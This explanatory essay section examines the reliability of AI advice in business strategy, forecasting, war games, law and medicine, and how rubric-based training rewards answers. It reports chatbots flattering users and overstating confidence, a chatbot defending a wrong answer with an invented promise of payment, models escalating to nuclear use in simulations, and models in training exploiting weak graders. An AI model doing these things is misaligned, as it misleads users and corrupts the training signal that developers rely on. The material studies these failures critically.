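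The models mostly made the same choices whatever the company. They preferred differentiation (offering something distinctive) to commoditization (competing with a standard product, usually on price). They also preferred using AI to augment workers over automating their jobs, and long-term goals over short-term ones. Rewording the prompt or asking for pros and cons often left these preferences in place, according to Rogelberg's *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (2026). Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, according to *AI Strategy Consulting*, a teaching summary from the University of Duisburg-Essen.

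A company learns very little about its own situation from advice that hardly varies from one company to the next, even when the advice is good. But the accompanying explanation will mention the company's own products and customers, so the advice will seem to be based on them.

Real strategists don't have to choose between two words, as the experiment required. Most companies automate some jobs and augment others, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both. A sensible answer to an artificial question could therefore look like a bias, and the triage tests that made health chatbots pick a lettered answer had the same problem. Still, a company has a limited budget, and recommending both can avoid the decision it asked about. The experiment is good evidence that models lean the same way when forced to choose, but weaker evidence of how they respond in a long conversation where an executive supplies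 figures and asks follow-up questions.

The experiment also has no known correct answers against which to check the models' advice. If long-term thinking is right for nine companies in ten, a model that always recommends it will be right nine times in ten. To show that the models give bad advice, researchers would need to test them on cases where the facts clearly favour the unfashionable option, or track the results of companies that took the advice.

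Romasanta and colleagues attribute the pattern to training text, in which words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commoditization" has unpleasant ones. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) similarly traces models' strengths and weaknesses to how often patterns occur in their training data. Both explanations concern pretraining, but approval training may strengthen the effect, since a rater who knows nothing about the company will probably like a forward-looking answer that is kind to its workers. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing the same model's choices before and after approval training.

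### A business decision with a right answer

Models can also make systematic mistakes where a formula gives the best decision. In the newsvendor problem, a shop has to order stock before it knows how much customers will want, and unsold stock is worthless. If each item sells for price p and costs c, the shop should order the quantity q at which

$$P(\text{demand} \leq q) = \frac{p - c}{p}$$

Suppose a newspaper sells for $10 and costs the shop $3, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. To maximize expected profit, the shop should order enough to meet demand 70% of the time, which is 70 copies. If a copy costs $7, the shop should order only 30. People tend to order too close to the average of 50, which is too few in the first case and too many in the second. They also order more after a busy day, even when one day's demand doesn't help predict the next.

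Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found that language models made the first mistake consistently and chased demand significantly more than people did. Some models built for efficiency did better than more complex ones. A manager can avoid these mistakes by having the model write a short program that applies the formula. This works because someone has already turned the decision into a calculation, which is rarely possible for a merger.

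### When the user argues back

An executive who doubts a recommendation can't look it up in a database, so the natural response is to challenge the model. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in which models tended to argue harder when challenged instead of reconsidering. The models added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, even when the original output was wrong.

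This finding and the one on sycophancy can both be true, though they look like opposites. They come from different models and tasks, and a model may apologise and then defend the same conclusion with better arguments. Whether a model backs down or defends its answer, its reply is weak evidence about whether it was wrong.

### Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser

Researchers can measure business advice by its results if enough businesses receive it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues did this in a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, first published in 2023 as *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They randomly assigned each owner either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

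On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly lost about 8%. (An early version of the paper put these figures at about 20% and 10%.) If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of 3.5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero because small firms' profits vary so much from month to month. A researcher who looked only at the average could conclude that the advice was harmless.

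An exploratory analysis of the messages suggested that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. They may also have been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business, or to absorb the loss if one failed. The experiment randomised who got the adviser but not what they asked or which advice they followed, so it can't establish the reason. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might answer hard questions better, but its advice would still depend on what the owner chose to tell it, as the chatbots' advice did in the Oxford medical trial.

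The result goes against a common hope that AI will help the least skilled most. It has done so in some tasks where users can see whether the output is any good. But a shopkeeper who follows advice to cut prices sees the effect only after losing the margin, and even then can't be sure the advice was to blame.

### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders describe sessions in which more than 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chip company Nvidia and predicted what the price would be in a month, when their forecasts could be checked. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT, which ran mainly on GPT-4o at the time. Everyone could then revise their forecast.

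People who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their final forecasts were less accurate than those of people who talked to colleagues. The chatbot's detailed answers may have made a rising price seem more justified than it was, whereas colleagues could express doubt.

The finding about optimism is sounder than the finding about accuracy. Everyone forecast the same share, so their errors weren't independent. A few good weeks for Nvidia could have made the ChatGPT users more accurate than their sceptical colleagues. To show that ChatGPT makes executives worse forecasters in general, researchers would need to test many different shares and periods, including some in which prices rose sharply. Almost nobody forecasts short-term share prices well, so the best response to any confident adviser may be to trust it less.

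### Advice in simulated wars

Public evidence about AI in military and diplomatic decisions comes largely from war games, because governments don't publish the advice they receive. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. Each turn, the models chose from a list of actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases one launched nuclear weapons.

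GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without approval training, was the most violent and erratic of the models. Approval training had probably made the other models safer in this setting. But raters can easily see that a nuclear strike is a bad answer, while they may miss a subtle mistake about deterrence, so the milder models' advice was not necessarily sound.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared AI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made many of the same broad choices but differed on particular actions. The models' behaviour also varied from one model to another and with the instructions the researchers gave. Agreement with experts doesn't prove good judgment here, because nobody knows what the experts' or the models' choices would have led to.

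Newer models still escalate readily. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them.

Such percentages depend heavily on the game. The designer decides which actions exist, how the opponent behaves and how much a country loses by backing down. The models may also respond as if the crisis were fiction, in which restraint would make a dull story. Human players don't face real deaths either, so a fair test compares people and models in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Although war games can't measure how often a model's advice would start a war, they can expose tendencies that a government would want to know about before using the model.

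### Forecasts can be scored

Forecasting offers a better test of strategic judgment, because reality eventually supplies the answer. Researchers usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

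Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose an event has a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 95% to sound decisive can expect 0.36. Human raters tend to mark down hedged answers, so a model that has learned to please them has learned to overstate its confidence, which worsens its score.

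ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so models can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported an adjusted Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The gap had been closing steadily, and based on that trend the institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since. AI is therefore already useful for judgments that involve forecasting, and an organisation can verify this by keeping its own record of how accurate the forecasts are.

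Good average scores can hide a consistent bias on one subject. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) compared models' forecasts about the war in Ukraine with the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events. Models given English-language sources rated the capture of territory as more likely than the markets did. Adding Ukrainian military sources partly corrected this. The bias did not affect questions about diplomacy, so an analyst who had checked the models only on those would have missed it. Market odds can be wrong too, but a shift in one direction that depends on the language of the sources is a reason to distrust the forecast.

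The models also predicted with high confidence that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit to a papal funeral. The prediction was sensible given how people usually dress for funerals, but it didn't account for something about Zelenskyy in particular. Because the question had a date and a definite answer, anyone could discover the mistake.

A strategic decision usually depends on several forecasts, and only some of them can later be checked. A company that enters a market can never check its forecast of what would have happened if it had stayed out. Accurate forecasts also don't show whether the adviser considered the best options or whether the company is pursuing the right goal.

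Even where outcomes are clear, an organisation may make too few decisions to judge its adviser. Suppose one adviser is right 70% of the time and another 60%. Telling them apart reliably takes about 350 independent decisions from each, by the formula used earlier for clinical trials. A company that makes one major strategic choice a year would need about 350 years to reach that number, while a forecasting benchmark can supply that many questions in a few weeks.

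## Why the systems are used unchecked and which checks help

A company that makes one major decision a year sees too few results to learn whether to trust its AI adviser, so it has to check the advice before acting on it. Lawyers can check more easily because databases hold most of the sources they cite, yet courts keep finding briefs that nobody checked. Automation bias is part of the reason. People also skip checks because checking takes time and often protects someone other than the person doing it.

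### What a check is worth, and to whom

Suppose a lawyer has a chatbot draft a memo, and there is a 5% chance that it contains an error costing $20,000. An hour of checking would cost $300 and catch 80% of such errors. The value of the check to the person who would do it is

$$\text{value} = p \times L \times d \times s$$

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss it would cause, d is the share of errors the check catches, and s is the share of the loss that falls on that person. A lawyer who would bear the whole loss gains 0.05 × $20,000 × 0.8, or $800, and should spend the $300. A lawyer who would bear only a quarter of it gains $200 and skips the check. On average, this saves the lawyer $100 and leaves the client $600 worse off.

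The check is worthwhile for the lawyer only if at least 37.5% of the loss falls on them. A malpractice claim or a fine raises that share, but only to the extent that the lawyer expects it.

Skipping the $300 check would make sense if the chance of an error were below about 1.9%, because the check would then cost more than it saved, even for someone who would bear the whole loss. But users have to estimate that chance from what they see. A lawyer who reads a polished memo and puts the chance at 1% values the check at no more than $160, when it is worth $800. Training that makes wrong answers more convincing therefore discourages checking, even if it doesn't make the model wrong more often.

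### Why checking loses out

AI has made drafting much less work, but somebody still has to read the result. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in Illinois, shows how unequal the work of drafting and reading can become. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that the insurer claims Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. He reminded her that she had signed a release. She then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed.

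Nippon Life alleges that she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, including one with a fabricated citation. The insurer's lawyers had to deal with those filings, even if each took little effort to write. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, but if the insurer's claims are true, sycophancy may have contributed.

Employers can also discourage checking without meaning to. A manager sees how many memos an employee finishes but rarely sees the errors they prevented, so a careful employee looks slow. Court orders provide only limited evidence of this. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, unlicensed law graduates wrote a firm's legal arguments and its lawyers didn't vet the citations, according to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026). This presumably saved the firm money, but it doesn't prove that anyone demanded speed. Employers can also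 encourage checking, as Penda Health did by tracking unresolved alerts and arranging coaching.

AI companies advertise their products as reliable while making users responsible for the errors. In the Illinois case, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" and argues that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse it to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The Daily Journal reports an allegation that in October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to stop users from obtaining tailored legal advice. Kalish thinks the company wants to promote the benefits while avoiding responsibility for the errors. OpenAI isn't necessarily contradicting itself, since people can benefit from a tool and still be responsible for what they file. But someone who hears mostly about the benefits has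 little reason to spend an hour checking the output.

Skipping the check often harms someone other than the person who skipped it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon lawsuit with 15 invented cases, the court permanently dismissed the claims, so the lawyers' clients can no longer pursue them. Nebraska's Supreme Court dismissed a divorce appeal after finding fictitious authorities in the brief. Opponents also incur legal fees. The lawyers in *Couvrette* had to pay $110,204, of which $94,704 was for legal fees and $15,500 was a penalty, according to Vaquill AI's breakdown. But most American decisions on AI errors by lawyers don't require a meaningful payment.

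### When the alternative is no advice

Many people use a chatbot without professional review because they can't afford a professional or can't find one in time. The best argument for letting them use it is that they would otherwise get no advice at all, so a chatbot can do a lot of good even if it is often wrong.

Suppose a tenant facing eviction has a 20% chance of keeping her home if she acts alone. Good advice raises this to 35% and bad advice lowers it to 5%. A chatbot that gives good advice 70% of the time raises her chance to 26%, and any chatbot that gives good advice more than half the time is better than no advice. But if she could have had a lawyer who would raise her chance to 40%, relying on the chatbot instead leaves her worse off. The argument therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done. According to the insurer, Dela Torre replaced a lawyer who had given her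 sound advice.

People without lawyers do use AI tools. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented people's filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Software that flags AI writing makes mistakes, and the figure doesn't show whether these people win more often. A court could find out by offering a chatbot to a randomly chosen group of them and comparing their case results with those of the rest.

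The evidence from medicine is stronger but less encouraging. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one. But the comparison group could search the internet, which is harder to improve on than having no information.

In one Kenyan experiment, Penda's clinical officers made fewer errors with AI support, at least in their written records. In another, struggling small-business owners did worse with it. AI seems safer as help for scarce professionals than as a replacement for them, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

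Some uses also allow a later check. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin lists several low-stakes uses, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. If the chatbot suggests a silly question, the doctor can say so.

People who lack access to a professional are justified in using these systems without one, but not in skipping every check. A tenant can search for a cited case on a free website before sending it to a judge. The argument from lack of access also omits the effects on people other than the user. If the tenant files ten motions based on invented law, her landlord has to answer them, and the court has less time for other tenants.

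### What professionals must verify

American lawyers had a duty to check their work before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer or self-represented party who submits a paper to a federal trial court in a civil case certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis. They must do so "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", in the wording reproduced by Counsel Stack.

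In July 2024 the American Bar Association applied its ethics rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Such opinions guide courts and state regulators but don't bind them. Under this one, lawyers should understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does, carefully review anything they submit to a court, and supervise the people who work for them.

How much review is enough remains a matter of judgment. An article in the National Law Review criticises the opinion for suggesting that good past experience with a tool may justify less checking, even though the same opinion calls these tools "a rapidly moving target". Experience can also mislead, because a lawyer who seldom checks will seldom find errors and may conclude that the tool is reliable.

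Florida has recently made the duty more specific. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) replaced differing local orders that required people to disclose their use of AI, and local courts can no longer require this. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, has represented that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

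This is a sensible trade, because a judge can check whether a case exists but usually can't tell whether someone used a chatbot. The rule doesn't define "accurately cited", so it is less clear whether a lawyer who cites a real case but misstates its holding would break it. Other courts see no need for a new rule. The Fifth Circuit considered one on AI and decided that its existing rules were sufficient.

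### Rules for health chatbots

Doctors who consult a chatbot remain responsible for the treatment they choose, and American device law relies on them to review the chatbot's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But professionals who can review a recommendation may still miss its errors, as the Pakistani trial with planted errors showed.

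That exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. But whether a product counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI states in its terms that its services aren't for diagnosis or treatment. Some states have added their own rules. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 against offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and since January 2026 California has forbidden developers to imply that an AI has a health-care licence. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for medical answers.

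Patients and their families are now asking courts to apply licensing laws to AI companies. In one lawsuit, parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida man's lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

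### When the provider is liable

A user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025, while the lawyer Liang dates it to January 2026 and notes that neither side appealed.

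The court held that an AI isn't a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the company. It classed the chatbot as a service, which meant the user had to prove the company was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and used common technical measures to reduce them. The user also hadn't shown actual harm, as Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*.

The Munich Regional Court I in Germany took a stricter view of false statements about other people. On 28 May 2026 it ruled against Google because the company's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German law had long protected search engines that merely list other people's pages. The court held that an AI Overview also composes new statements, some of which appear in none of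 the pages it cites, so Google is liable for them as its own.

Google couldn't rely on readers to check, because the summary reads like a complete answer and carries no visible warning. The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. The order was interim, and Google said it would appeal, Security Management reports. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may get a chance to settle the question in a related case from Hamm.

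The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Chinese user had seen the warnings and could have looked up the campus, whereas the German publisher hadn't asked the question and couldn't correct the answer before strangers read it.

American courts have dealt mainly with false statements about people. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the statement as fact, and because Walters could show neither fault nor recoverable harm (Tedone, 2026). Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, warns that the claim was so weak that the ruling is a poor guide to stronger ones. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suits over such statements have no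 prospect of success.

A Delaware case may provide a stronger test. On 24 July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck that Google's former chatbot Bard had spread false accusations of sexual assault about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't make Google liable. The Illinois case raises the separate question of whether OpenAI practised law without a licence. The insurer relies on a statute written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois also has a 1917 statute banning corporations from providing legal services.

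None of these decisions ordered a provider to compensate a user for bad professional advice. Where warnings protect a company, its cheapest response is to display more of them, which won't help readers find the errors. The Munich ruling gives Google more reason to reduce errors, because a warning to readers would not have undone the harm to the publisher. Providers also have an advantage over users in reducing errors, since one improvement to the model can prevent the same error in thousands of conversations.

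### Checks on the sources

Even a user who wants to check an answer has to choose how. The available checks catch different errors.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Name and citation of a source | Whether it exists | False quotations and misstated findings |
| Quotation comparison | Quoted words and the full source | Match, near match or no match | Paraphrases and quotations out of context |
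| Reading for support | A claim and the full source | Whether the source supports the claim | Later reversals and missing sources |
| Second model | The draft, preferably with its sources | A list of suspected errors | Errors that both models make |
| Independent expert | The question and the facts | A separate judgment to compare | Mistakes common in the profession |
| Outcome tracking | Dated advice and later results | An error rate over many cases | Each error until after it has done damage |

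A lookup catches invented cases almost perfectly if the database is sound, but fakes can get into databases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), after Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. The companies removed the text within days. Both have also sometimes linked a fake case to the real decision with the same volume and page number. Such a link opens a genuine decision, so a proper lookup also compares the parties, court and year.

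Court orders give a rough idea of how many errors someone would miss by only looking up whether the cited cases exist. In *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, a Texas lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and attributed quotations to six real cases that didn't contain them. A lookup would have exposed the two nonexistent cases but none of the false quotations. It would have found no errors in *Farris*, because every cited case was real.

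A program that compares quotations with the full text would have flagged all of those. It has to allow for brackets and other legitimate changes, or it will produce too many false alarms. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Comparing quotations would have caught the 16 and perhaps none of the other five. These counts probably overstate how much the check helps, because courts, too, find false quotations more easily than misleading summaries.

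Only someone who reads a source can tell whether it supports a claim. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a lawyer already sanctioned for defective citations described a real district court decision as one from the Tenth Circuit, a higher court whose rulings carry more weight. The judge doubted that this was only human error. A search for the case's name would have confirmed that the decision existed, but anyone who read it would have seen that it came from a district court.

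Reading the cases also costs more than looking them up. At 15 minutes a case, reading the 20 cases cited in a brief takes five hours, or $1,500 at the rate in the earlier example. A lawyer who bears little of the loss will be tempted to stop after the lookup.

Carefully reading a decision won't show whether a later court overturned it, so lawyers use citators, services that list later decisions citing a case. Citators are also incomplete, since UNC Law Library found that Lexis's citator listed 289 later citations of *Mata* and Westlaw's listed 265. Reading the cited cases also won't reveal a better case that the chatbot left out.

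### A second model as critic

Reading takes a lot of time, so people are tempted to leave it to another AI. The lawyer in *Noland* told the court that he had run his ChatGPT-edited briefs through other AI platforms to check for errors. Either those platforms failed to flag the fabricated quotations or he overlooked their warnings.

A critic works best when it has the sources. If it sees only the brief, it has to judge a quotation from memory, which is how the quotation came to be invented. If it also has the court's opinion, it can compare the two and point to the passage that contradicts the claim. The lawyer can then read one paragraph instead of 30 pages, though this depends on the critic choosing the right paragraph.

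The best evidence on which checks help comes from medicine. Ratings from other models helped physicians who had been given flawed advice, and experts endorsed most of the AI's alerts at Penda. Having an AI check a person's work, as Penda does, has an advantage because a tired clinician and a language model are less likely to make the same mistake than two language models are.

A critic can also raise false objections, and approval training may make them sound convincing. Someone who accepts every objection will remove correct statements along with wrong ones. Asking the critic for a passage from a source, rather than a verdict, gives the user something to check.

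### Experts who see the case

An expert can find a missing exception or a bad strategy that checking the cited sources won't reveal, but only with access to more than the finished draft. In the Nigerian study, doctors who had only the health workers' notes saw improvements, but doctors who had examined the patients mostly did not see them. A lawyer reviewing a memo needs the client's documents, and should ideally form a view before reading the AI's.

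Specialists who look carefully can catch many errors, as the American radiologists did with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. But those radiologists had the images, and a reviewer with only a written summary would probably catch fewer errors. Experts also miss errors that most of their profession shares, such as a treatment that everyone uses but no trial has tested.

When several people are responsible for a document, each may assume that somebody else has read it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, one lawyer drafted motions with his firm's own AI platform, and two others signed them without reviewing them. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motions did not exist. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at one firm used AI to outline a brief, and lawyers at another firm incorporated the outline into the brief without checking it. A firm can avoid relying on such assumptions by recording who opened each source.

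Expert review costs a lot more after the damage is done. In *Lacey*, the firms had to pay $26,100 for the special master, a lawyer the court appointed to handle such disputes, and another $5,000 to the other side. Even their revised brief contained about half a dozen AI errors.

### Tracking errors and outcomes

A firm can get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its own work. Suppose it examines n memos thoroughly and finds no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting this at 5% gives a simple upper limit:

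$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the audit finds no errors in 300 memos, the firm can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If an error would still cost $20,000, the $300 check is then worth at most $160 per memo, so the firm could reasonably drop it and keep the lookup, which costs very little. If the audit instead finds errors in 15 memos, the error rate is about 5% and the check is worth its price.

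Auditing a sample works better for citations and contract terms than for advice on a merger, because the auditors have to be able to recognise an error. For strategic advice, a company can at least write down the adviser's predictions before acting and compare them with the results. In either case, the error rate applies only to the kind of work the company examined and the version of the model that did it, so the company has to start a new sample when the provider updates the model.

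## Replacing approval with expert rubrics and checkable rewards

Audits and second readings catch errors only after a model has made them. Developers have also begun trying to prevent errors by changing what they reward in training. They still use preference data, especially for the kind of writing that lawyers and consultants ask for.

### What developers reward now

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, lists a different source of reward for each kind of task.

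| Kind of task | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|
| Logic, code and following instructions | Programs that apply fixed rules |
| Science and mathematics | An AI model that verifies the answer |
| Search | An AI model that checks whether the answer names the right things |
| Research reports | An AI judge with a rubric, which marks points as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied |
| Tasks with no verifiable answer | A reward model that learned from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other |

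In this scheme, the reward for advice on legal strategy would come from the rubric judge or the reward model. StepFun's reward model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and penalises length, which addresses one known weakness of reward models. But it learns from preferences, so it can inherit the raters' blind spots. DeepSeek relied more on rubrics for V4, using them for hard-to-check tasks in general.

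Anthropic discloses much less. It still pays people to choose between answers, but in describing how Claude Opus 5 was trained, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has only one sentence on everything after pretraining. It states only that the company aimed to align the model's behaviour with Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. A hospital or law firm can't tell from this how much of the reward came from people, AI graders or automatic tests, or whether anyone with a law degree ever rated a legal answer.

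### How a rubric becomes a reward

To reward a model with a rubric, experts first write criteria for a question and give each one a weight. The weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. A grader, usually another language model, then decides whether each criterion applies to the answer. A program combines these verdicts into a single reward, for which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula:

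$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the grader decides the criterion applies and 0 otherwise. An answer earns points for each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids. Dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 39°C. A fever at this age can be a sign of a serious infection, so the baby needs to go to hospital. Answer A says so and explains why. Answer B also explains the danger and asks whether the baby is feeding, but tells the parent to see a doctor tomorrow.

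| Criterion | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to emergency care now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains why a fever is dangerous at this age | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks about feeding and alertness | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reward | | 22/25 = 0.88 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

Training now favours A, even if a hurried rater would have found B just as reassuring. Rubrics improve on approval mainly because the experts decide what a complete answer needs before they see one. A rubric can therefore penalise omissions, which raters and patients tend to miss.

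The example also has a flaw that real rubrics can share. Answer B earns 0.60 even though its advice could kill the baby, because points for minor criteria partly offset its critical failure on emergency care. Raising the weight for emergency care from 10 to 50 would lower B's score to 0.23, but the experts would have to anticipate the problem for every question.

High average scores can hide the same problem. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the best model it tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every criterion on only 40.4% of 75 tasks. Even a model that rarely misses a criterion can get such a result. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 in about 36% of attempts. This matters for a legal memo because one missing exception can decide the case.

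### HealthBench and its graders

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. A group of 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries wrote criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. HealthBench adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the highest possible total, so answer A would score 15/18, or 83%, and answer B 8/18, or 44%.

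HealthBench is a test that other developers, including Anthropic, also use. An AI grader applies the criteria, so the scores are only as reliable as its verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to criteria the answer met and criteria it missed. Human graders agree with one another about as well on HealthBench. A good AI grader can therefore apply a doctor's rubric roughly as reliably as a second doctor can, but two careful graders still disagree on many verdicts.

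*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a 14.6% gain on HealthBench over the original model without using human preference data or a stronger model as a teacher. The method relies on the fact that judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and it worked better on larger models.

### What happens when a model trains against the grader

A grader that does well on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers from a model trained to satisfy it. Suppose the grader in the fever example carelessly counts "see a doctor tomorrow" as sending the baby to emergency care. Answer B then earns the full 25 points and beats A, so the model learns to give the dangerous advice.

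Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong grader in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92%.

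During training, the researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. With the weak grader, all three panel members rejected 39% of the new medical credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, all three rejected between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, whose scores didn't depend on either grader, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving and reached 0.316.

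So a grader that was right five times out of six ended up wrong about most of what it newly rewarded. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of the two things a criterion asked for. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about seven times less often. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a larger one didn't eliminate the problem.

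*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but acknowledges that rubrics make the reward depend heavily on the grader. Both claims may be true. A grader's random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if the grader always accepts answers that meet only half of a criterion, the model can learn to meet only half.

Even a perfect grader can't penalise an error that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong grader. AI judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics had only positive weights, so the model could gain by adding claims and wasn't directly penalised if some were false. No doctors took part in this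 comparison, and they might have chosen differently. But AI judges often favour longer answers, which makes it more significant that those without the rubric preferred the original model.

Automatic tests have gaps too. Bao and colleagues found that a model trained only on their test of logical implication wrote short, repetitive snippets that passed the test but were poor explanations. They got better results by combining the test with a second score for quality.

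### AI judges that mark down expert writing

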